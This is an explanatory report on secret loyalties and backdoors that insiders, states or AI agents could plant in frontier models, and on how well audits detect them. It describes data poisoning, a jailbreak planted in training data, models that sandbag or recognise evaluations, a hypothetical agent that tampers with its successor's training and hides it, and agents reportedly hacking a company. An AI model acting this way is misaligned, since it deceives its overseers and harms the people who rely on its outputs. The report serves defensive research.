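# Trust in AI developers: who needs assurance against insiders, and against which threats

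## What is a secret loyalty, and what is assurance?

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model to make it advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use the model. The actor, which researchers call the principal, may be a state, a company or a single person. Assurance, a term from security engineering, is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that the party relying on the claim can assess. People who depend on the most capable AI models need assurance against secret loyalties because a few companies make those models, and almost nobody who depends on them can watch the companies do it. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. An Ernst & Young survey cited in *AI Integrity*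 (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, found that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a very large network of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights automatically, through repeated small adjustments in response to examples. If someone tampers with a conventional program, an engineer can in principle find the line of code that does the damage, but tampering with a model may leave only a slight difference spread over billions of weights.

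The company first collects and filters text, images and other material, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, it runs the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Outsiders can influence this stage by publishing material where they expect the company to collect it, and staff can influence it through the sources they choose and the filters they write. Banerjee and Aarne report that researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. They take the result to suggest that a small number would be enough for a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since frontier models are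 much larger, but the result is evidence against assuming that a very large training set makes a few bad documents harmless.

Post-training makes the base model usable. The company trains it further on selected examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Whoever selects the examples or sets the reward can change how the model behaves. Most of this material is private, so tampering mostly requires inside access, though outsiders could also tamper through user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect, but give no measurements to show, that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data because companies expect attacks from strangers more than from colleagues.

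Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model's test results meet their specification. A person who controls only the tests cannot change the weights, but can mislead the company about them by omitting a test or misreporting its result. After the model is approved, engineers combine it with filters and other software and release it to the public, to selected customers or only to colleagues. Between approval and release, someone with enough access could replace the tested weights with others. Each update after release is another opportunity to change the model.

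AI companies also use their models internally to help build the next ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have published about this. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase, as of November 2026. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for long tasks, generate and filter pre-training data and supply reward signals in post-training. People still set the general direction and make the major decisions to proceed or stop. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the companies chose what to measure and outsiders see little of internal use. The report mainly covers models that have gone wrong by accident, but the same role in development would be just as useful to a model that somebody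 had tampered with, because its work feeds into every earlier stage of the next model.

These data, code, computers and approvals make up the training pipeline. An insider is a person who has legitimate access to any part of it and misuses that access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person whom an organisation has trusted with access and who abuses that trust in a way that could do damage. The paper notes that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". Applied only to people, the term covers staff, contractors and executives, including the chief executive.

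### Which models have a secret loyalty?

Kwon and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed the loyalty to operators, auditors or users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, makes explicit that somebody must also have caused the loyalty intentionally. "Loyalty" here means a systematic bias in what the model writes and does, and need not imply that the model feels anything.

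Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on who must be unaware of it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a loyalty concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. This fits an engineer who deceives an employer, but it fits less well if the chief executive orders the tampering, because then part of the developer knows. A definition that requires the loyalty to be hidden from operators, auditors and users covers both cases, so it is better when the leadership may itself be under suspicion.

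Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour. It runs from a trigger the attacker picks in advance, such as a particular phrase, to a loyalty that is always active, with the model assessing each situation for opportunities to act on it. Action breadth is the model's freedom in what it then does, from a single action the attacker fixed beforehand to whatever the model judges useful to the principal. Both are matters of degree, but combining their extremes gives four cases.

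| | The attacker fixes the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A coding model inserts a known flaw when a certain phrase appears | A password switches on a general disposition to help the principal |
| **Always active** | A model ranks the principal's products first in every comparison | A model assesses in every task what would help the principal, and whether anyone would notice |

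The triggered backdoor of the older security literature belongs at the top left, and the continuously active loyalty at the bottom right. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) explains that the attacker sets both the trigger and the behaviour of a standard backdoor during training, whereas for a secret loyalty in the fuller sense the attacker supplies only a goal and the model works out the actions when it is in use. This demands much more of the model, which must in some form represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and must judge whether acting on a given occasion is worth the risk of detection.

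"Backdoor" and "secret loyalty" therefore overlap without either containing the other. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that, by Banerjee and Aarne's account, entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and allowed users to get round its safeguards. That was a backdoor, but it served anyone who knew about it, so it had no principal and involved no loyalty. A continuously active loyalty, for its part, has no trigger and so is not a backdoor. (Banerjee and Aarne keep the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for loyalties without triggers, which makes their category narrower than Kwon's.)

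Parts of the table may already be possible. Kwon and colleagues state that researchers can train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that these evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs. Banerjee and Aarne also consider basic backdoors feasible, but think that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf. Part of that judgement may be becoming outdated. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly, which is at least one ingredient of situational awareness. This is still far from showing that anyone could reliably build the model at the bottom right of the table.

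### Favouritism, accident and theft

A company may train its model to recommend the company's own products and say so in a model spec, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. This is an overt loyalty, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. An overt loyalty may still be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders as a separate risk from hard-to-detect secret loyalties. However, people can object to an overt loyalty without first having to discover it, as they would with a secret one.

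Misalignment is the general term for a model's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, and it can arise by accident in training. A secret loyalty, by contrast, is one that someone deliberately gives the model. Unlike an accident, this involves a person who had to gain access to the pipeline, may have left traces there and can fear punishment. But that person can also study the company's tests and prepare the model to pass them. Kwon and colleagues see a modest advantage for defenders because a loyalty is directed at someone in particular, which gives them something specific to look for.

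A model's behaviour alone may not show whether someone deliberately made it favour a person. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company described the behaviour as unintended. If that is right, the model favoured a particular person and no one had told its users, but the case falls outside the definition of a secret loyalty because nobody had put the favouritism there on purpose. An observer who saw only the model's answers could hardly have established whether the favouritism was deliberate, because that depends on what people did during training, and the evidence is mostly in the company's records.

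Stealing a model's weights is a different kind of wrong from tampering with the model, though security discussions often put the two side by side. Information security aims to protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic) and availability (the service keeps running). For AI, Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, and they apply it to the weights, the training data and the infrastructure. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the original model behaves, whereas tampering with the training data breaches integrity even if nothing is stolen.

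A company could encrypt its weights, watch every outgoing connection and admit only vetted staff, and still release a model with a secret loyalty because one of those staff altered the post-training data. Roughly speaking, measures against theft restrict read access, but preventing tampering requires restricting write access, which many insiders need to do their jobs. Some measures help with both, most obviously reducing the number of people with access. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, to defend against someone swapping one set of weights for another. But checksums don't reveal earlier tampering with the data, because the company will have approved the resulting weights and the checksum will match.

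They think that market incentives already protect availability, because an outage immediately costs revenue, and that work such as *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, partly addresses confidentiality. They find no comparable framework for integrity.

### What does assurance consist of?

People can trust a company without having any assurance about it. Martin and Mercer define trust as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Those expectations may rest on evidence, reputation or very little. Assurance is more demanding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), following an international standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". NIST adds that assurance is typically relative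 to specific claims, which credible evidence must support. Its *System Assurance* entry explicitly includes vulnerabilities that someone inserts on purpose at any time in a system's life, so the concept covers tampering during training.

NIST's definition leaves implicit who needs the confidence and whom they fear, and both matter a great deal when the suspect may be inside the company. It is better to treat assurance as a relation with four parts: a relying party, meaning anyone who acts on the claim, has assurance of a certain claim, against a certain adversary, on certain evidence. Changing one part can remove the assurance. Suppose a company logs every change to its training data, and the log's administrators report to the chief executive. The log may give the chief executive good grounds to believe that no engineer made an unrecorded change. But it gives very little assurance to a government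 customer who fears the chief executive, because the chief executive's subordinates keep the log and the customer has never seen it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty for people deciding which AI system to use. A company's statements may draw on inside access, but its conflict of interest makes them less credible. Outside assessors may be more credible but often don't have that access. The paper also distinguishes audits that can rule out error from more thorough ones that can rule out deception by the company. Choosing between them is in effect deciding whether to treat the company as a possible adversary.

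Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a security team tells the chief executive that "this model is safe." Nobody can check that statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a danger, a version of the model or a possible adversary, and it is hard to say what finding would prove it false. A claim that could be checked is "Between 1 March and release, no single employee changed the training data or weights of version 4 without a second employee's recorded approval." Here the relying party is the chief executive and the adversary is one employee acting alone. The evidence is the record of approvals, compared with the changes found in the data and weights, and a single unapproved change would refute the claim. This much narrower claim does not cover two employees who collude, poisoned material from the public web, or the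 chief executive, so anyone who worries about those needs a different claim and different evidence.

In the first stage of assurance, the company's leadership has justified confidence that no individual has tampered with a model. In the second stage, parties outside management have justified confidence that nobody, including the leadership, has tampered with it.

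## Who could tamper from inside, and who is exposed?

Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a frontier model: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. For each they give the motive, skills, means of access and consequences of discovery. They think nation-states are the most likely to attack, and rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely. Terrorists would mostly have to poison public data from outside, so they have little bearing on tampering from inside.

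To work out who needs assurance against whom, it is better to divide the possible tamperers into seven types: a lone employee, an employee recruited by a foreign state, a small group that controls the training pipeline, the chief executive, the company as a whole, a government that pressures the company, and AI agents that do research work. A single category of insiders is too coarse because it covers both a junior engineer with a grievance and a chief executive who can dismiss that engineer and change the security rules. Banerjee and Aarne do discuss executives separately in their text.

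### Employees acting alone

An employee might tamper out of ideology or a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne consider money a less likely motive, because criminal groups can earn more for less effort by stealing model weights or demanding ransoms. Someone could in principle bias a model's advice on certain shares and trade ahead of it, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt this would be profitable. Their reasoning fits outsiders better than staff, since an employee already has the access a criminal group would have to gain.

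People who train models routinely handle the data, code and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's would. Anthropic's published research on "sleeper agents", its name for models with backdoors, describes a simple method for creating them that anyone with access to post-training could copy. An employee who is caught may face civil claims and prosecution. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but otherwise prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has ruled on whether that act covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

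The closest public examples come from xAI. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk had played no part. The company removed it. On 14 May Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

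If these accounts are accurate, unapproved changes reached the public twice in three months, and users noticed them before xAI said anything. However, a system prompt is much easier to inspect and correct than a model's weights, because it is a short text and the company can undo a change by deleting a line. Nobody has shown that either change served the person who made it, and on Babuschkin's account the employee in February meant well. Banerjee and Aarne's list of motives omits this kind of insider, who acts unasked out of zeal for the company or its owner. Outsiders have only xAI's word for what happened. Both changes concerned subjects on which Musk had strong public views, and anyone who suspected that the order came from higher up could not check.

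### Employees working for a foreign state

A foreign state can give an employee money, technical help and perhaps a refuge, and the employee gives the state access it would otherwise have to gain by hacking. The state faces diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions, whereas the employee may go to prison. Banerjee and Aarne rank states first because they have strong strategic incentives, large budgets and a record of attacking industrial control systems and nuclear programmes.

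*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure people after they join the company. It has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its employees.

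US courts have already convicted insiders at technology companies of helping foreign states. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* recalls the 2022 conviction of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who spied for Saudi officials trying to unmask their critics. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, NDTV reported in a story from Reuters. CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the earlier indictment of that employee, the engineer Linwei Ding. Prosecutors alleged that he began copying files in May 2022, a month before the chief executive of a Beijing company offered him more than $14,000 a month. Google noticed only in December 2023. On that timeline, a company that watched only for signs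 of foreign recruitment might have missed him at first.

The most recent case is still before the courts. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The complaint, described in the Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, alleges that on 30 September staff found an encrypted recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. It also alleges that cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorised to attend meetings there, and that security staff later found a similar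 device in a bag he had left unattended.

Prosecutors then reported finding dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, many about possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also say the engineer was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. One of them, a member of the royal family, had tried to recruit him for an AI venture, but prosecutors did not say in their filing whether this person told him to record anything, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026).

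Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at a hearing the following week, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

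Alfozan is charged with eavesdropping, and a conviction would not show that anyone tampered with a model. OpenAI says it has no indications that he improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the case suggests that an employee could record sensitive meetings for weeks before colleagues noticed. NDTV reported that, according to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The same article reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, and that staff had long warned about this. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

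In all of these cases, the insiders took information out or allegedly tried to. The cases are good evidence that states look for insiders at technology companies and sometimes find them, but not that any state has persuaded one to alter a model. It is also hard to infer much from the absence of prosecutions for tampering, because investigators can look for the files a thief copied, whereas a tamperer doesn't need to copy any.

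### Small groups and chief executives

Where a company requires a second person to approve sensitive changes, a small group can make changes that a lone employee cannot, because its members can approve one another's work. The group might be two or three senior researchers and an administrator of the training computers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole process, which could make such a group more powerful. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few researchers who do understand it. A group may have the same motives as an individual, or share a conviction about what the model ought to do. But each new member is another person who might confess, quarrel with the rest or make a mistake, and all of them risk prosecution.

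Chief executives rarely edit training data themselves, but they can have others do it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Such a leader might want a model that shapes public debate and policy, or one that serves private interests. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in capabilities, when rules and oversight have not caught up. A chief executive has a lot to lose, but is less likely to be investigated, since most of the people who would investigate are subordinates. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act looks even harder to apply to someone who can authorise their own access.

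In July 2025, Grok 4 was found to defer to Musk, who ran xAI, the company that made it. According to xAI, when someone asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this. If that explanation is right, the model could start deferring to the company's leader without anyone ordering it to. Users found out because they could see the searches as the model worked. A chief executive who wanted a secret loyalty would presumably make sure that the model left no such traces, so the episode is little evidence of whether outsiders would notice a deliberate attempt.

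### Whole companies and the governments that lean on them

A company may make it policy for its model to quietly favour its products or its position on regulation. The leadership has complete access, and the employees who carry out the policy may see it as ordinary product policy rather than tampering, in which case they have no reason to report it. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news networks and social media platforms already enforce editorial positions, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred.

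They cite Volkswagen as one precedent for the dangers of power without accountability. The carmaker deceived regulators by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims over one group of these cars, but the prospect of such a large cost had not prevented the fraud.

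Governments have reasons to want hidden influence over a widely used model, including intelligence gathering and help for national industries. A government doesn't need a spy inside the company if it can pressure the chief executive as a regulator or major customer, or by invoking national security. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a state risks diplomatic damage and potential sanctions, but their estimate mainly concerns attacks on another country's companies. A government faces less danger at home because it has a large say in who is prosecuted and what stays secret. It may also regulate the company, which would be a conflict of interest.

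No public evidence shows that any government has asked an AI company to build a secret loyalty into a model. But the companies' ties to governments are close enough to make a foreign customer wonder. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, and the company has hired from the CIA, Constantin reports. Such people may be well suited to catching foreign spies, but they offer little reassurance to a customer who fears the US government. Investment can create similar doubts. Humain, a state-backed Saudi firm, invested $3 billion in xAI, according to The Straits Times. Investing in a company is very different from asking it to alter a model, but a wary customer would want to know about the investment.

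### AI agents

AI agents that do research work can have direct access to training data and infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. If discovered, the agent would be retrained, modified or decommissioned. These are hardly punishments in the human sense. They would deter the agent only if they frustrated its goals, and in that case it would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

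They doubt that current models could do this, but expect that to change soon. NDTV reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Breaking into a company is different from altering a successor's training unnoticed, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the threat by arguing that agents cannot carry out serious attacks.

An agent takes the place of a human accomplice if a person instructs it to insert a secret loyalty, or if someone has already made the agent secretly loyal. As agents do more of the work, a would-be tamperer needs fewer people. If an agent instead passes on its own goals, it is spreading misalignment rather than a secret loyalty.

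### Are leaders the greatest risk?

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed model. The backdoor in DeepSeek R1 served no particular person or group, and the changes to Grok's prompt did not alter its weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful secret loyalty is by definition one that outsiders have not found. Without such cases, any ranking of who might tamper has to rest mostly on incentives and opportunities.

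Davidson and colleagues think that foreign adversaries and government officials might introduce secret loyalties into AI models, but that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. Today, a chief executive would need engineers to build a secret loyalty, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. If obedient AI systems replaced those engineers, the chief executive could order the systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without any other human knowing. Those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, until armed forces and other powerful institutions relied on models that served one person. Leaders could also reserve the most capable models for themselves and use them to devise loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would not detect.

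In one of their scenarios, this begins without a conspiracy. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some employees ask for further ethical constraints, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then insert a secret loyalty into the next model if a leader tells it to and doing so is legal.

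The argument depends on AI far more capable than the models available when it was published in April 2025, and on institutions using such systems. People still direct the work at AI companies, so a chief executive would need some human help today. But a weaker version of the argument may already apply, because one willing engineer might be enough if the chief executive could keep reviewers from looking closely.

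There is a good case for worrying more about states, at least for now. They have money, expertise and patience, and there is solid evidence that they seek out people inside technology companies. There is also a case for worrying more about ordinary staff, because many more of them than executives work directly on training. In the cases above, the only unauthorised changes that an AI company has acknowledged were, by its own account, made without the leadership's approval. But this evidence is lopsided, because companies report on what their employees do and prosecutors pursue foreign agents, while a chief executive's tampering is unlikely to appear in the company's own account of an incident.

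Banerjee and Aarne estimate who is most likely to attack, while Davidson and colleagues are concerned with who could do the most damage, including through a coup. States and staff could well be more likely to tamper in the next few years, and leaders could be more dangerous later. Planning for a disloyal chief executive makes sense even if one seems improbable, because a safeguard that the chief executive cannot override will usually stop an engineer too, while a safeguard against engineers may do nothing to stop the chief executive.

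### Who needs protection from whom

Six parties rely on the claim that nobody has tampered with a model: the company's leadership, its board, a long-term benefit trust if there is one, regulators, government customers and the public. A long-term benefit trust, such as Anthropic's, is a body that has no financial stake in the company but can appoint some or most of its directors.

In each cell of the table, the first entry shows whether the party needs protection from that tamperer, and the second shows how strong the party's motive is to look for tampering. The entries are judgements about incentives and don't cover whether the party has the means to look. They are based on the assumptions that both the leadership and the board have approved any tampering by "the company as a whole", and that under government pressure the leadership has agreed and told nobody else.

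| Tamperer | Leadership | Board | Trust | Regulator | Government customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone employee** | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong |
| **Employee recruited by a foreign state** | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong, unless its own state did the recruiting | Yes / strong |
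| **Small group** | Yes / strong, except for any leaders in the group | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong |
| **Chief executive** | Yes for the other executives / weak | Yes / mixed | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong |
| **Company as a whole** | No / none | No / none | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong |
| **Government that leans on the company** | No / none | Yes / weak | Yes / mixed | Yes / weak if it belongs to that government | Yes / weak at home, strong abroad | Yes / strong |
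| **AI agents** | Yes / mixed | Yes / mixed | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong | Yes / strong |

A company's leaders have a strong motive to guard against tampering by their staff, but not by themselves. Other executives need protection from a disloyal chief executive, but their careers depend on that person. Directors have a duty to investigate, but they may owe their seats to the chief executive and may fear that a scandal would lower the company's value. The trust has a stronger motive because it has no shares to protect, although its members might be embarrassed if directors they appointed had missed something.

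The leadership has mixed motives for guarding against AI agents, because extra security slows research and the companies are competing on speed. A board that represents investors is under much the same pressure.

A company that has reason to look for tampering may still not tell its customers what it finds, even when they and the company fear the same engineer. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, researchers at an AI company discover that its coding model has been inserting flaws into customers' software for nine months. The customers can no longer tell safe code from compromised code, and have to rewrite systems from scratch. A company that made such a discovery would badly want to repair the model, but it could be tempted to do so without telling them.

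### One loyalty, inserted by three different people

Suppose ministries in several countries use a model to compare bids for military drones, and somebody has added a few hundred examples to its post-training data. The model now tends to find slightly better reasons for buying from one manufacturer, but denies any preference when users ask. The weights are identical in all three versions of the story, so no test of the finished model could tell the versions apart.

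In one version, the culprit is an engineer who took money from the manufacturer. The leadership gains nothing from this and could lose important customers, so it wants to find the examples. If the company keeps reliable records, its security team can compare the training data with the approved changes and find unauthorised additions. All six relying parties want this search to succeed. The ministries can partly rely on the leadership's self-interest if they can make sure it tells them the result.

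Now suppose the culprit is the chief executive, who secretly owns a share of the manufacturer. The chief executive tells a manager to add the same examples as part of a project to improve the model's advice on procurement, and two people approve the change in the usual way. The security team compares the records with the data and finds nothing wrong, because they match. An investigator would have to ask what the examples were for and who stood to gain from them. The directors have good reason to ask, but much of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive. The trust, the regulator and the ministries still want the truth, and they need evidence selected by someone other than the chief executive.

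Finally, suppose the company's home government wants the manufacturer to win more orders abroad, and asks the chief executive to arrange this and keep the request secret. Nobody at the company has taken a bribe, and the records are again in order. The home government's defence ministry may lose little, because it may already buy from this manufacturer. The regulator is part of the same government, and the directors, if they hear of the request, may worry that asking questions would break the law. The foreign defence ministries have the strongest motive to investigate, because they are choosing their drones on biased advice, but they have little access to the company and no authority over it.

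A foreign ministry that suspects a bias cannot tell from the model which of these explanations is true. If it accepts the company's internal records as sufficient, it assumes that the culprit was no more senior than an engineer. Without that assumption, it needs evidence that neither the chief executive nor the home government controls. As a partial alternative, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. If the same people have not tampered with the other models too, this could expose the preference for one manufacturer, but it would not show who put it there.

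## Can tests of a finished model rule out a secret loyalty?

No existing test can rule out a secret loyalty in a finished model. If one could, the ministries comparing drone bids could run it themselves and would not need to know what happened inside the company, whether they feared an engineer, the chief executive or a government. Auditors sometimes find hidden behaviour, but their success depends heavily on what they already know and what they can examine, and a model may pass simply because they looked in the wrong place.

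### How often auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers study this question through auditing games, in which some of them plant a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that game discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The result is encouraging, but only four teams took part, and the objective did not serve anyone in particular.

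Auditors did worse in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Taylor and colleagues warn that their game offers no quantitative guarantees, because it involved only ten models and a team cannot play again once it knows the answers.

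To get results that others could repeat, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these was a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

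With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many passages of raw text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where a model may reveal things it conceals when answering as an assistant. But success depended heavily on the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. No tool improved on the chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points with the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble.

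Banerjee and Aarne argue that white-box methods, in which the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal workings, can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, and they consider black-box tests alone inadequate for national security. In AuditBench, however, white-box tools helped the agent modestly with some of the easier models and on average made it slightly less successful with the harder ones, partly because it failed to make use of the evidence. One tool showed that a model was processing the input and output formats of programming competitions, a direct clue to its habit of faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

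This is weak evidence against white-box auditing itself, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, released in October 2025. A stronger model or an experienced person might have followed up the clue. In late 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought people were still better at detection than automated agents.

AuditBench also cannot show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was one to find. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find, and could report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

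### The value of knowing the principal

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) included clean models, and all the hidden behaviours it tested were secret loyalties. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model with a secret loyalty would encourage a user to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician, but only if the user already showed extreme views that would benefit that politician. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

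The auditors had only black-box access. They questioned the model directly, had it continue an answer or a supposedly private scratchpad that they had started, had it continue raw text, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger repeated this at five levels of knowledge, with 150 attempts per model at each level. The table gives the percentage of attempts that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers removed false positives by hand.

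| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

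Auditors who knew only whom the loyalty served had some success, while those who knew only when it would appear found nothing. Direct questions worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model when the auditor could name the politician it served, succeeding in 17% of attempts.

These percentages are for single attempts, so they understate what a whole audit could find. A rate of 3.3% means five of the 150 attempts revealed the loyalty, and one clear admission might be enough to start an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger could recognise a true admission because they knew the right answer. An AI judge flagged 106 attempts across all the models, and they upheld only 71 of them on review. Models under pressure often invent secret objectives, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have found it harder to tell a real confession from an invented one.

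Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds longer conversations with a model and looks for troubling behaviour. Unless they told it both the principal and the activating condition, its scores did little to separate loyal models from clean ones. When they told it both, the loyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but the clean 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Someone who counted such answers without testing a clean model for comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

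Comparing principals is a partial remedy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, attempts succeeded 18% of the time when they named the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time when they named one of four other politicians. An auditor could in theory repeat this for every plausible principal and condition and look for the one that stands out. But 20 audits for each combination of 100 principals and 100 conditions would total 200,000, and Lamerton and Roger consider a search of even moderate breadth too expensive.

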